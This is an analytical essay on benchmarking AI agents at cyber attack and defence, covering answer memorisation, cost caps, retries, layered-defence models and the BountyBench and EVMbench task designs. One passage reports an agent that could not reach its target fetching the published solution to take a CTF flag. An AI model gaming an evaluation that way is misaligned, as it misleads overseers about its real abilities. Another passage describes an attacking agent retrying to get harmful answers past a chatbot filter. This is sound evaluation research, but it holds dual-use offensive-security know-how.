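Splunk's security team wrote the BOTS questions for a contest in 2016. Kovar (2018) announced in *Boss of the SOC Scoring Server, Questions and Answers, and Dataset!* that anyone could download the logs and that Splunk would send the questions and answers on request. Exercises with hints have been on the open web since. Kassianik and colleagues filtered their agents' web searches to exclude published solutions, but filtering searches can't remove what a model learned in training.

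They asked the questions without tools in two versions, one of which included the official answers to earlier questions in the same investigation. They ran each version only once per question.

| Model | Defence score with all tools | No tools, earlier answers given | No tools, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% |
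| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% |

The models may have guessed some of these answers or inferred them from the earlier ones, but the differences between models are hard to explain without memorisation. Terra's and Sol's scores differ by less than a point when they have tools and by 38 points when they have only the earlier answers.

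Remembered answers raise the defence score and also flatten the curve of score against budget, because an agent that already knows an answer can give it for a few cents under any cap. Opus 4.8 could earn about 75% of the points without opening the logs, so only about 19 points of its final score could depend on searching, and therefore on money. This may partly explain its small gain of 2.6 points. Kassianik and colleagues do not report how DeepSeek v4 Flash scores without the logs, though its flat defence curve is their strongest evidence.

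Fable 5's result is better evidence that a good defender needs few searches. It had little prior knowledge and still earned 88.4% of the points with about three tool calls per run. The replay at $0.80 did not include Fable 5.

In the full trial, the defenders' prompts also included the correct findings from previous questions for 23 of the 31 questions, which together carry 85% of the points. This copies the contest, where each answer leads to the next, but a human team that gets an early answer wrong has to continue from its mistake, and these agents did not. A BOTS score therefore measures follow-up work on a case that someone else has already partly solved. Real investigators also start without knowing which questions to ask. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) comes closer to that by giving agents raw Windows logs with no questions or hints and requiring them to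 identify the exact times of the malicious events.

Kassianik and colleagues did not test the attacking agents for prior knowledge of Cybench, although it is public too. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 runs by six models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on four sets of CTF challenges. They looked for evidence that the agent had carried out an attack before the flag appeared. On Cybench, 31.0% of the recovered flags were supported by neither an attack nor a verified chain of reasoning.

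Across all four sets, 151 of the unsupported flags were exposed where the agent could read them, and only 17 came from memory or from looking up a solution. In one Cybench run, Opus 4.8 could not reach the target machine, so it found the organisers' published solution online and took the flag from there. Flags are long arbitrary strings, which are probably harder to remember than the numbers and addresses that answer most BOTS questions.

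An agent can also remember how to solve a challenge and then carry out the steps properly, which Milner and colleagues would count as a genuine attack. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found in *CTFusion* that three older models solved 14.4% of an established set of challenges but 6.3% of those in live contests, for which no solutions yet existed. The live contests may have been harder. But when Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenges, the models solved 35 of 360 instead of 49. This 29% drop may understate the effect of prior knowledge, since a model can't reliably obey an instruction to forget.

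Both scores in the trial therefore reflect prior knowledge that was not counted in any budget. An assessor can't assume that the two amounts cancel out, because nobody has measured them in the same way.

### What the dollar cap leaves out

Kassianik and colleagues counted the cost of tokens, web searches and domain records, but not of servers, Splunk itself, data storage or the time analysts would spend checking the results. They also treated log searches as free. These omissions favour agents that search a lot. If every tool call had cost one cent more, DeepSeek v4 Flash's bill for the defence runs would have risen from $43.50 to $88.00, and Opus 4.8's from $28.80 to $34.83.

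Checking the agent's answers is probably the largest cost the cap leaves out, and it falls mainly on defence. An attacker who submits a flag learns at once whether it is right. In a real investigation nobody holds the official answer, so someone has to check the agent's conclusion before acting on it. If an analyst who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each answer, that adds $5, more than twice the cap on the agent. The engineers who sorted through the reports on AISI's platform had the same problem. Attackers also have to pay for things like rented servers and risk getting caught, but these tests record neither.

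The published cost per solve is three times the cost per successful run, because it divides the bill for all three rounds of runs by the number of challenges solved in an average round. For DeepSeek v4 Flash on attack, the published figure is $1.45, but the cost for each of its 101 successful runs is $0.48. At a budget of $0.80, the model had 89 successes at $0.34 each. The full budget added 12 more at about $1.54 each, so the model's steady gains on attack quickly became expensive.

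### Two tasks and no contest

The attackers in this trial solved puzzles and the defenders studied logs of attacks from 2016, so neither side could affect the other. The scores show how attack performance varies with the attacker's budget and how investigation performance varies with the defender's. Neither gives a value of Garfinkel and Dafoe's F(A, D), which depends on both budgets at once. Unlike the active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues call for, the defenders here investigate long after the damage, and they earn the same points for an answer however long it takes to find.

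The shared harness removes some differences that usually spoil comparisons, such as separate scaffolds and separate ways of counting costs. An assessor could keep the harness and reduce the remaining differences by having the AI attacker break into a network that records logs, then giving those logs to the AI defender. The logs would be new, so the answers could not be in any model's training data, and the assessor could vary how long the defender had before the attacker finished.

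## Lohn's models: what repeated attempts are worth against layered defences

Kassianik and colleagues gave their attacking agents three fresh runs at most challenges and reported the average. A real attacker with three tries needs only one of them to work. If each fresh run at a target succeeds 30% of the time, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^k

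which is 66% for three runs and 97% for ten. The same agent can therefore score 30% or 97% depending on whether the assessor reports one try or the best of ten.

Assessors report both the average success rate per run and the share of tasks solved at least once. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on one suite and solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once on another. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install software on a victim's machine and keep their access, counts a task as solved if any one of three runs succeeds. DeepSeek V4-Pro solved 38% of its tasks this way, so its average per run could be anything from 13% to 38%. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists how many tries earlier reports allowed: 3 for Cybench, 10 for a joint British and American government test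 of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent with a 30% chance per run would score above 99.9% with 30 tries.

Repeated attempts favour the attacker because the defender has to hold every time. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, measures this with pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. A defence that holds in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of holding ten times in a row.

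### Averages over many targets

The conversion from 30% to 97% is valid for one target but not for an average over unequal tasks. Suppose an agent averages 30% on ten challenges. If it solves each of them 30% of the time, ten tries at each will raise its average to 97%. If it always solves three and can never solve the other seven, ten tries at each will leave its average at 30%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this on mathematics problems and on attempts to make chatbots answer harmful requests. For any single problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all problems fell much more slowly, because attempts on a few very hard problems kept failing. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the average success rate after k tries as 1 −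 E[(1 − p_i)^k], where p_i is the success rate on problem i. This is never higher than the figure an assessor gets by putting the average rate into the simple formula, so that shortcut can overstate the value of retries but never understate it.

The formula applies to The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, because it is a single target. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in AISI's April test. The 95% interval for its success rate per run is about 7% to 65%, so its chance of at least one success in ten more runs is between about 50% and nearly 100%. Retries add little for models that almost always or almost never succeed. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished AISI's harder range in all 12 runs, so another run could only be quicker or cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol never finished that range, and nobody knows whether a hundred runs would have helped.

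Retries also use compute. Ten runs on The Last Ones, each capped at 100 million tokens, can use a billion tokens. Comparing an attacker's best of ten runs with a single run by a defender gives the attacker up to ten times the defender's budget, even if the cap per run is the same.

### Independent attempts against several defences

A network usually has several defences between an intruder and anything valuable, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for unknown flaws leaves this out. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) asks how many such layers a defender needs if AI makes attacks far more numerous. Existing large automated attacks use copies that all do the same thing, so they tend to all fail or all succeed against a given target. Lohn considers attackers creative enough to make each attempt different.

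In the simplest version, which Lohn calls a blockade, an attempt has to get past all n defences. Each one fails to stop it with probability p, independently of the rest, so a single attempt succeeds with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Lohn considers weak defences, each of which an attempt has a 43% chance of getting past. With ten of these defences, the risk that at least one attempt gets past them all is about 0.1% for five attempts and about 66% for 5,000. With 18 defences, the risk from 5,000 attempts falls to about 0.13%.

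When the risk is small, the formula simplifies to N ≈ L / p^n. Each extra defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 1/p, or about 2.3 in this example, so eight more defences offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. This is much more favourable to defenders than Breunig's rule that they must outspend their attackers. Lohn also assumes that all defences are equally strong, which is the worst case for a given average strength. For example, two defences with p = 0 and p = 1 average 0.5 but together stop every attack.

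The result depends heavily on p. If p is 0.9, a defender needs about 66 more defences to offset a thousandfold increase in attempts, and p may be higher for current models on weakly defended networks. A model that completes a 32-step range in 30% of its runs gets through each step about 96% of the time, if the steps are equally hard and independent. At that rate, the defender would need more than 180 extra defences. The comparison is rough because the steps of a range are not the same as defences in Lohn's sense, but no company could run 180 extra layers. Lohn acknowledges that AI might raise p by inventing better tactics, and that each added defence may slow down or annoy the system's users.

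### Are the attempts and the defences independent?

Lohn's formula needs independence in two places, and failures of independence push the answer in opposite directions.

If attempts resemble one another, the formula overstates the attacker's chances. If 5,000 runs of one model contain only 50 different approaches, the attacker's chance of getting through ten defences is about 1%, not the 66% the formula gives. Wei and colleagues found that further training can reduce variety in this way. After ten training passes over its own successful hacking runs, a model did better on a single try at the practice challenges, but its solutions became less varied, and it did worse than less heavily trained versions when each had many tries. An assessor who picks the model with the best single-run score may therefore pick the wrong one for an attacker who retries.

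If defences share a weakness, the formula understates the attacker's chances, often by a wide margin. Suppose one attempt in a thousand finds a way round all the defences at once, such as an administrator's password that works everywhere. With 18 defences and 5,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of success is then 99%, not the 0.13% the formula gives. Even if only one attempt in a million finds such a route, the chance is about 0.6%, and adding more defences cannot bring it below about 0.5%. The misconfigured router on AISI's hardest range was an accidental weakness of this kind.

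Shared weaknesses look like the more serious problem for Lohn's argument. Many defensive layers in a real company depend on the same login system or the same few administrators, and an attacker with thousands of tries has a good chance of finding out which ones do.

### Why equal speed-ups still matter

Lohn's second model describes a delay strategy, in which each defence need only slow the attacker. Getting past a defence takes the attacker a time τ, during which the defender detects intruders at a rate λ. The chance of getting past one defence undetected is e^(−λτ), and for all n defences it is e^(−λτn). If τ equals the average time to detection, λτ is 1, and an attacker passes each defence undetected 37% of the time.

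If AI makes both sides s times faster, the attacker needs τ/s per defence and the defender detects at a rate of sλ, so λτ stays the same, and with it the chance that any one campaign succeeds. But each campaign ends sooner, so an attacker can fit s times as many into a year.

Lohn estimates the number of campaigns from how many defences an intruder typically passes before the defender notices. The published formula mistakenly uses e^(−λτ) where the derivation calls for 1 − e^(−λτ). The correction multiplies the number of campaigns by 1.7 when λτ is 1, but does not change the conclusion. If 1,000 attackers face 20 defences and keep trying for 100,000 times as long as it takes to get past one, the corrected formula gives them about 63 million campaigns and a 12% chance that at least one succeeds. If both sides become ten times faster, that chance rises to 73%, and adding three defences then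 lowers it to 6%.

A paired trial that runs one campaign per session would miss this. An assessor who replaced the models on both sides with versions ten times faster would see the same success rate and might report that the balance had not changed.

Changes in relative speed matter much more. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, λτ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chance that a campaign gets past 20 defences becomes about 22,000 times higher. The defender would need 40 defences to undo that. Lohn thinks it is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Network scans and file transfers are already about as fast as they can be, attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid alerts, and defenders can slow some actions down by requiring a person to approve them.

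### Attackers that learn and can be caught

So far a failed attempt has taught the attacker nothing. In Lohn's third model, an attacker who breaks one defence can pass it freely from then on and goes to work on the next. "Attempt" here means one try at one defence, with many tries in a single campaign. If each try works with probability p, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking a defence, so n defences cost

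n(1 − p)/p

failed tries. Without any detection, layers would then be a weak protection, since the work grows only in proportion to their number. What protects the defender is that each try may give the attacker away. If a try goes undetected with probability u, Lohn puts the chance that a whole campaign goes undetected at u^(n(1−p)/p), and the chance that at least one of N_A attackers succeeds at

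L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^(N_A)

Lohn's example has 15 defences, each taking 20 tries on average to break, a 5% chance of detection per try, and 100,000 attackers. The formula gives a risk of 4.4%, consistent with the paper's "less than 5%".

But the formula uses the average number of tries as its exponent, and some lucky attackers break a defence on the second or third try, before anyone is likely to have noticed. With 100,000 attackers, the lucky ones determine the result. At each defence, a try has a 5% chance of breaking through, and a failed try has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance of breaking through before being detected is therefore p / (1 − u(1 − p)), or 51%. The chance of getting through all 15 defences this way is about 1 in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would be expected to succeed, and the risk of at least one break-in is 99%.

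The table compares the two calculations when the defender doubles one thing at a time.

| Defence against 100,000 attackers | Risk by Lohn's formula | Risk when the number of tries varies |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn's example | 4.4% | 99% |
| Twice as many defences | 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |
| Each defence twice as hard to break | 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| Detection twice as likely per try | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |

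Lohn's broader claim still holds after the correction. With 22 defences instead of 15, the risk falls back below 5%, and three or four more are enough to offset a tenfold increase in attackers. But the advice on what to improve changes. Lohn's formula makes the three improvements nearly interchangeable, whereas once luck is counted, adding defences helps far more than strengthening the existing ones.

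The model leaves out two things that matter for trials. The first is that a defender who catches one attacker and changes a stolen password also stops everyone else who has it, so the model is too pessimistic about defence in this respect. The second is that attackers can share what they learn. Lohn leaves this out because defenders might be listening, but that reason doesn't apply to a single operator running a thousand copies of one agent, so here the model may be too optimistic. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of an opinion piece by Lohn, is more pessimistic than the paper and warns that layered defence may break down against attackers who adapt and work at large scale.

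Wei and colleagues found some experimental support for the idea that learning beats blind repetition. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, 36 CTF challenges written for high school students, and it solved 58% of them in a single run. When it could retry, letting it rewrite its own instructions after each failure worked better than simply starting again, and took only one extra call to the model per try. With computing time worth less than $36, the best methods raised its starting score by more than 40% in relative terms. The model is old and the challenges are easy, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current agents.

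### What a failed attempt costs

Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts. A downloaded program is the same on every attempt, but a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords changes as the attacker tries. They allow the attacker only one attempt in the second case.

Most real targets lie between these cases. Suppose an attacker keeps trying, each fresh run succeeds with probability a, and each failed run has probability d of leading the defender to shut the attacker out for good. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability a / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − d)).

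| Chance that a failed run gets the attacker shut out | Attacker with a 30% chance per run | Attacker with a 5% chance per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 34% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 5% |

A trial that caps both sides at one attempt corresponds to the bottom row. It treats every failure as final, even though an attacker could come back. In the Hack The Box matches, 28% of attackers got in on their single run. Three runs could have raised that to 63% at most, if their outcomes were independent, or left it at 28%, if the same machines had resisted every time.

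A trial with unlimited retries and no detection corresponds to the top row, where both attackers always win eventually, despite a sixfold difference in skill. The 97% for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones belongs in this row because AISI's ranges carry no penalty for setting off alerts. To find out what retries are worth, an assessor therefore has to measure d, by recording how often a failed run produces an alert and whether the defender acts on it. In AISI's exercise on its own platform, the basic alerting system stayed silent, which suggests that d may be low in practice.

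Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a target, builds a copy of it, and improves their agent on the copy before attacking the real target. Attempts on the copy use compute and carry no risk of detection, so an assessor should count them in the attacker's token budget but not in the risk of being caught.

Defenders can also use the time between attempts. If a defender repairs the weaknesses that each failed attack exposes, the attacker's chance of success falls from one run to the next, and the runs are no longer independent. Suppose the attacker starts at 30% and each repair halves that chance. Ten runs then give a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 97% without repairs. Repairs take tokens and time, and may break things, so they belong in the defender's budget just as retries belong in the attacker's.

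### RvB: alternating attempts, with the attack log handed over

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternated attack and repair on a web application for managing a pharmacy, with ten selected vulnerabilities. In each round, an attacking agent built on CAI probed the application and wrote a report with the name of the vulnerable file, the faulty code and an explanation of the cause. A defending agent received the report and the source code, wrote a patch and restarted the application to check that it still worked. The next round started from the patched version. Both agents used Gemini 3.0 Flash and started each round with no memory of the last, so anything they had learned carried over only through changes to the application.

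The attacker and defender had unequal numbers of attempts. The attacker had up to 30 turns per round, while the defender could retry a failed repair up to three times. The experiment ran for at most five rounds and ended early if the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same for three rounds in a row.

Huang and colleagues compared this alternating version with a group of cooperating defensive agents that had no attacker to learn from. The alternating version started behind, passed the cooperating agents in the third round, when it defended 80% of the vulnerabilities, and reached 90% in the fifth. None of its repairs broke the application, whereas the cooperating agents' repairs disrupted it in up to 60% of cases. The token counts cover the whole process.

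| Arm | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alone | 576,140 | 17,742 | 593,882 |
| Cooperating defenders, no attacker | 5,943,099 | 310,093 | 6,253,192 |
| Attacker and defender alternating | 4,800,430 | 305,329 | 5,105,759 |

The alternating arm did better with 18% fewer tokens, so a larger compute budget can't explain its lead. Information probably explains it, since the attack report showed the defender which file to look at. Huang and colleagues attribute the token savings to this.

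The counts don't show how the alternating arm's tokens were divided between the two sides. If its attacker used about as many tokens as the attacker working alone, the defender had between seven and eight times the attacker's budget. That is only a guess, since an attacker facing a patched application may need to search longer.

In Lohn's terms, the defender here detects every successful attack and learns exactly how it worked. Real intruders don't give their victims this information, so the experiment is closer to a company hiring friendly hackers than to a contest. The 90% is also based on only ten vulnerabilities in one application, nine of which were defended. Huang and colleagues count a vulnerability as defended if the attack on it fails and the application still works, and the attacker found only seven working exploits over the five rounds. At least two of the nine were therefore probably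 never exploited. The defender may have repaired them while working on similar code, or the attacker may have been too weak to exploit them in 30 turns. Ten fresh attacks on the final version would have helped to separate these explanations.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues did count attempts. The attacker had up to 30 tries per request to get a harmful answer past a chatbot's filter, and the defender wrote new filter rules after each round. The average number of tries per successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1, and the cost of a round rose from about $1.00 to $4.31. After four rounds, the filter stopped only 45% of the requests. With a cap of five tries per request, it would almost certainly have looked much stronger.

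## BountyBench and EVMbench: what each side is told about the flaw

The defender in Huang and colleagues' experiment probably did well because it had the attacker's report, which named the faulty file. In two benchmarks of real flaws, BountyBench (2025) and EVMbench (2026), agents given a description of the flaw mostly scored 30 to 60 points higher than agents that had to find it. A trial that gives the description to only one side can therefore produce a large gap between attack and defence scores that has little to do with how hard either job is.

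### Steps of prior knowledge

An assessor can increase prior knowledge in steps. In the table, each step adds to the one above it.

| What the agent has | Attacker in this position | Defender in this position |
|---|---|---|
| The system's address | An outsider | Hardly anyone, except a firm that scans clients from outside |
| A login to the running system | A customer, an employee or a password thief | A company running software that it bought and can't read |
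| The source code | Anyone attacking open-source software, or a disloyal developer | The software's maker |
| The type of flaw | Someone trying common weaknesses one after another | An owner with a vague warning from a scanner |
| The full bug report | Someone exploiting a published flaw | A maker who has just received the report |
| The patch | Someone comparing the old and new versions of a program | A user who only has to install it |

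Real people often skip steps. For example, an attacker may have a published report about a commercial product but not its source code. In the Hack The Box matches, the attackers were on the first step, and the defenders were on the third because they had root passwords.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) varied these steps for attackers, which had to break into 15 web applications and spread through eight simulated company networks. At the lowest level, an agent had only an address. Higher levels added the vulnerable pages or a map of the network, and then the type of each flaw or the names of published ones. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks from the address alone. More concrete hints raised these figures to 33.0% and 46.3%. On AISI's tasks, five times as many tokens let recent models solve only about another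 8%. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a hint can clearly help as much as a lot of extra compute.

*CyberGym* (2025) also varies how much the agent is told, but its lowest level gives more information. The agent must write an input that crashes an old version of a program but not the repaired one. Level 0 provides the source code, level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of the crash, and level 3 adds the patch. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic, because a developer often has the code and a bug report and must reproduce the fault. Level 1 is just as realistic for a criminal who reads a security notice about open-source software.

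The description can also be wrong. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338. The model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks at level 1, but 78.8% if a pass requires evidence that it triggered the intended flaw. Ding and Wu say that these verdicts still need independent checks.

### BountyBench: three tasks for each flaw

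A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw in someone's software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. The flaws had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is turned into three tasks, and in all three the agent can read the source code and use a running copy of the system.

In Detect, the agent must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The exploit counts if it works on the current version but fails on one where Zhang and colleagues have repaired a listed flaw, or if it visibly damages the running system. In Exploit, the agent also gets the bug report, the script that will check its work, and any details it needs. In Patch, the agent gets the bug report and must change the code so that a prepared exploit fails and the system's own tests still pass.

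One flaw let any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another user's project. A Detect agent had two users' logins and had to find the flaw itself. An Exploit agent had the report on the flaw and the identifier of the project to delete. A successful Patch agent added a few words to one line of code so that users could delete only their own organisation's projects.

The table shows the share of the 40 flaws on which each agent succeeded. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. "Custom" is a simple scaffold that Zhang and colleagues wrote, and the other two are commercial coding tools.

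| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch | Patch minus Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | +30.0 |
| Codex (o3) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | +42.5 |
| Codex (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | +57.5 |
| Custom (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | −7.5 |
| Custom (o3) | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | −2.5 |
| Custom (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | −5.0 |
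| Custom (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% | +5.0 |
| Custom (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% | +12.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better at defence in Claude Code and slightly better at attack in the custom scaffold. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the coding tools have special functions for editing files, which help with patches but not with exploits. Compute also differed, since the custom agents could call the model up to 50 times, reading at most 8,192 tokens each time, while the coding tools had no limit. The Codex agents refused 11% to 14% of the time, which may also have lowered their attack scores.

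BountyBench gave each agent up to three attempts at a task, each a fresh run with one submission, and stopped after the first success. Counting the best of three attempts suits attackers better than defenders, who may not know which of their three patches would have passed the hidden tests.

The Patch test also uses only one exploit per flaw. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that uses an attacking agent to test the system's own patches. The attacker got around the patch in 41 of 101 runs, although every patch had blocked the original exploit. If 41% of Codex's successful patches could also be bypassed, its Patch score would fall from 90% to about 53%, not far above the 47.5% it scored on Exploit with o3. The real figure could be quite different because the flaws and models were not the same.

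### What each hint was worth

Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacking agents more information in four steps. The table shows how many of the eight agents had a success rate clearly above zero at each step, and the cost of running all eight.

| What the attacking agent had | Agents clearly above zero | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code, running system and logins (Detect) | 1 of 8 | $1,175 |
| The same, plus the type of flaw | 2 of 8 | $1,048 |
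| The same, plus the title of the bug report | 8 of 8 | $977 |
| The full report and the checking script (Exploit) | 8 of 8 | $384 |

Telling agents the type of flaw helped only a little. Telling them the title, often a single line, made the biggest difference to how many succeeded at all. Costs fell partly because agents that succeed early need no further attempts. The same dollar cap would therefore limit an agent that has to search for the flaw much more than one that has the report.

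An attacker can use compute to make up for lacking some of this information. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard catalogue has fewer than 1,000 types of weakness, so an attacker could run an agent once for each type. With the type as a hint, a task cost about $3.30 on average, including repeated attempts. At that rate, trying the 27 types in BountyBench would cost about $90 per system, and trying 1,000 would cost about $3,300. That puts a rough upper limit on what the hint is worth. An attacker can't guess the title of a report this way.

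An agent that can search the web can also find information meant for a higher step. The title of one report, about the file-transfer program curl, contained the flaw's public identifier. Claude Code used the identifier to fetch the curl project's own description of the flaw, which gave it more information than Zhang and colleagues had intended at that step.

BountyBench also puts a dollar value on success. Counting each bounty once, its eight agents together completed Patch tasks worth $14,794 and Detect tasks worth $5,825. The totals rise to $69,508 and $9,700 if a bounty is counted again for each agent that earned it. On either count, the gap between Patch and Detect is a poor guide to the value of defence, because the Patch agents could start only after somebody had found the flaw. The software's owners paid, on average, about a quarter as much for a repair as for the report of the flaw.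 By that measure, the information that Patch agents got free was worth about four times as much as the work they did.

### How later models do without the report

BountyBench has no task in which a defender has to both find a flaw and repair it. This is common among repair benchmarks. *CWE-bench* compares eight of them and reports that four always give the agent a description of the flaw, a bug report, an input that triggers the flaw, or its location in the code.

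*ZeroDayBench*, one of the other four, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on finding and repairing 22 new critical flaws, with five levels of information. According to Paper Notes' summary of the work, the best pass rate at the lowest level of information was 14.4%.

Agents have since become much better at this. In *CWE-bench*, published in November 2026, the agent gets a real project and a description of who might attack it, but not the type, place or number of flaws. It has an hour and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 made a complete repair in 67% of single attempts, and solved 79% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a complete repair in 58% of single attempts, at 4 cents per attempt. On BountyBench, the custom agents of 2025 had the full report and three attempts, and repaired 35% to 60% of the flaws. The tasks differ, and 2026 models would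 surely do better with a report, but defenders clearly need a report less than they did.

Finding flaws has improved as well. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system found 44 of 46 flaws from BountyBench. This isn't directly comparable with the 12.5% that the best agent scored on Detect in 2025, for two reasons. The system only had to report the known flaws, which is easier than producing the working exploit that Detect requires. It also learns its search patterns from a collection of published flaws.

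### EVMbench: the same names for different tasks

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often holds money, so a flaw may let an attacker take the money at once. *Introducing EVMbench* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from about 120 flaws, most of which auditors found in public competitions. It has three modes. In Detect, the agent must report the flaws in a project. In Patch, it must remove them without breaking the contracts. In Exploit, it must drain the funds from contracts on a private test blockchain.

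The Patch task in EVMbench normally comes without a bug report, unlike the one in BountyBench. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that, at launch, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws it attacked and repaired 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, at 45.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 model, thus scored less than half as well on Patch as o4-mini had on BountyBench in 2025. Smart contracts may be harder, which could explain part of the gap, but the missing report seems to explain most of it.

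*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) quotes the results of the original hint experiments. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken, and human help raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Together with GPT-5.3-Codex's 41.5%, these figures allow four comparisons of attack and defence.

| | Defender without a hint (41.5%) | Defender with a hint (90.2%) |
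|---|---|---|
| **Attacker without a hint (65.2%)** | Attack ahead by 24 points | Defence ahead by 25 points |
| **Attacker with a hint (95.7%)** | Attack ahead by 54 points | Attack ahead by 6 points |

Depending on which of these cells an assessor picked, they could report anything from a large lead for attack to a large lead for defence. The gaps are approximate because the scores come from at least two models and the exploit tasks use a smaller, selected set of flaws. By one measure, hints helped both roles about equally, as each side gained more than four-fifths of the points it had been missing.

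Hints may help less on contracts in real use. EVMbench concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Peng and colleagues tested this on 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they used, so no model could have remembered the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 of 20 cases. But five agents, including one with that model, made 110 attempts of up to six hours each, and none produced a profitable attack.

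If finding the flaw were the only difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 should have succeeded in about 14 of its 22 tries. It succeeded less often, which is good evidence that building the attack was also hard for models of February 2026, though newer models may well find it easier. Peng and colleagues gave the exploiting agents no hints on these cases. Testing the agents with hints as well would have shown directly how much of the failure came after they found the flaw.

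The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the EVMbench data and found that the answer key also includes at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody can exploit in practice. A hint about one of these would lead an attacker to attempt an impossible exploit, while a defender could still "repair" the flaw.

### The report or the role?

The error to avoid is comparing a defender who has the bug report with an attacker who has to find the bug. Write P for the defender's success rate and A for the attacker's, with a subscript of 1 for a side that has the report and 0 for a side that doesn't. The gap in the faulty comparison then has two parts:

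P₁ − A₀ = (P₁ − A₁) + (A₁ − A₀)

The first bracket compares the roles when both have the report. The second is the value of the report to an attacker, and has nothing to do with defence. For Codex with o3 on BountyBench, the faulty comparison puts defence ahead by 77.5 points, of which 42.5 come from the role and 35 from the report. On EVMbench, it puts defence ahead by 25 points, with −5.5 from the role and 30.5 from the report, so all of the apparent lead comes from the report. Zhang and colleagues avoid the error by comparing Patch with Exploit when they discuss the balance between attack and defence. Readers could still easily make it from the paper's headline figures, which put 12.5% on Detect next to 90% on Patch.

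Testing each side with and without the report prevents this. Each of the four combinations matches a different real situation.

| | Defender without the report | Defender with the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker without the report** | Nobody has reported the flaw. Which side finds it first? | A researcher has told the owner privately. Can the owner repair it before an attacker finds it? |
| **Attacker with the report** | The attacker has bought a secret flaw, or the owner has missed a public notice. Can a general search of the code close the hole in time? | The flaw is public. Is it quicker to write an exploit or to repair the flaw? |

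The top left cell matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for unknown flaws. The bottom right is the fairest comparison of attacking and defending, because neither side has to search. The bottom left, where only the attacker knows the flaw, is probably the most worrying for a company with little security staff. BountyBench covers neither left-hand cell, because all its defenders have the report.

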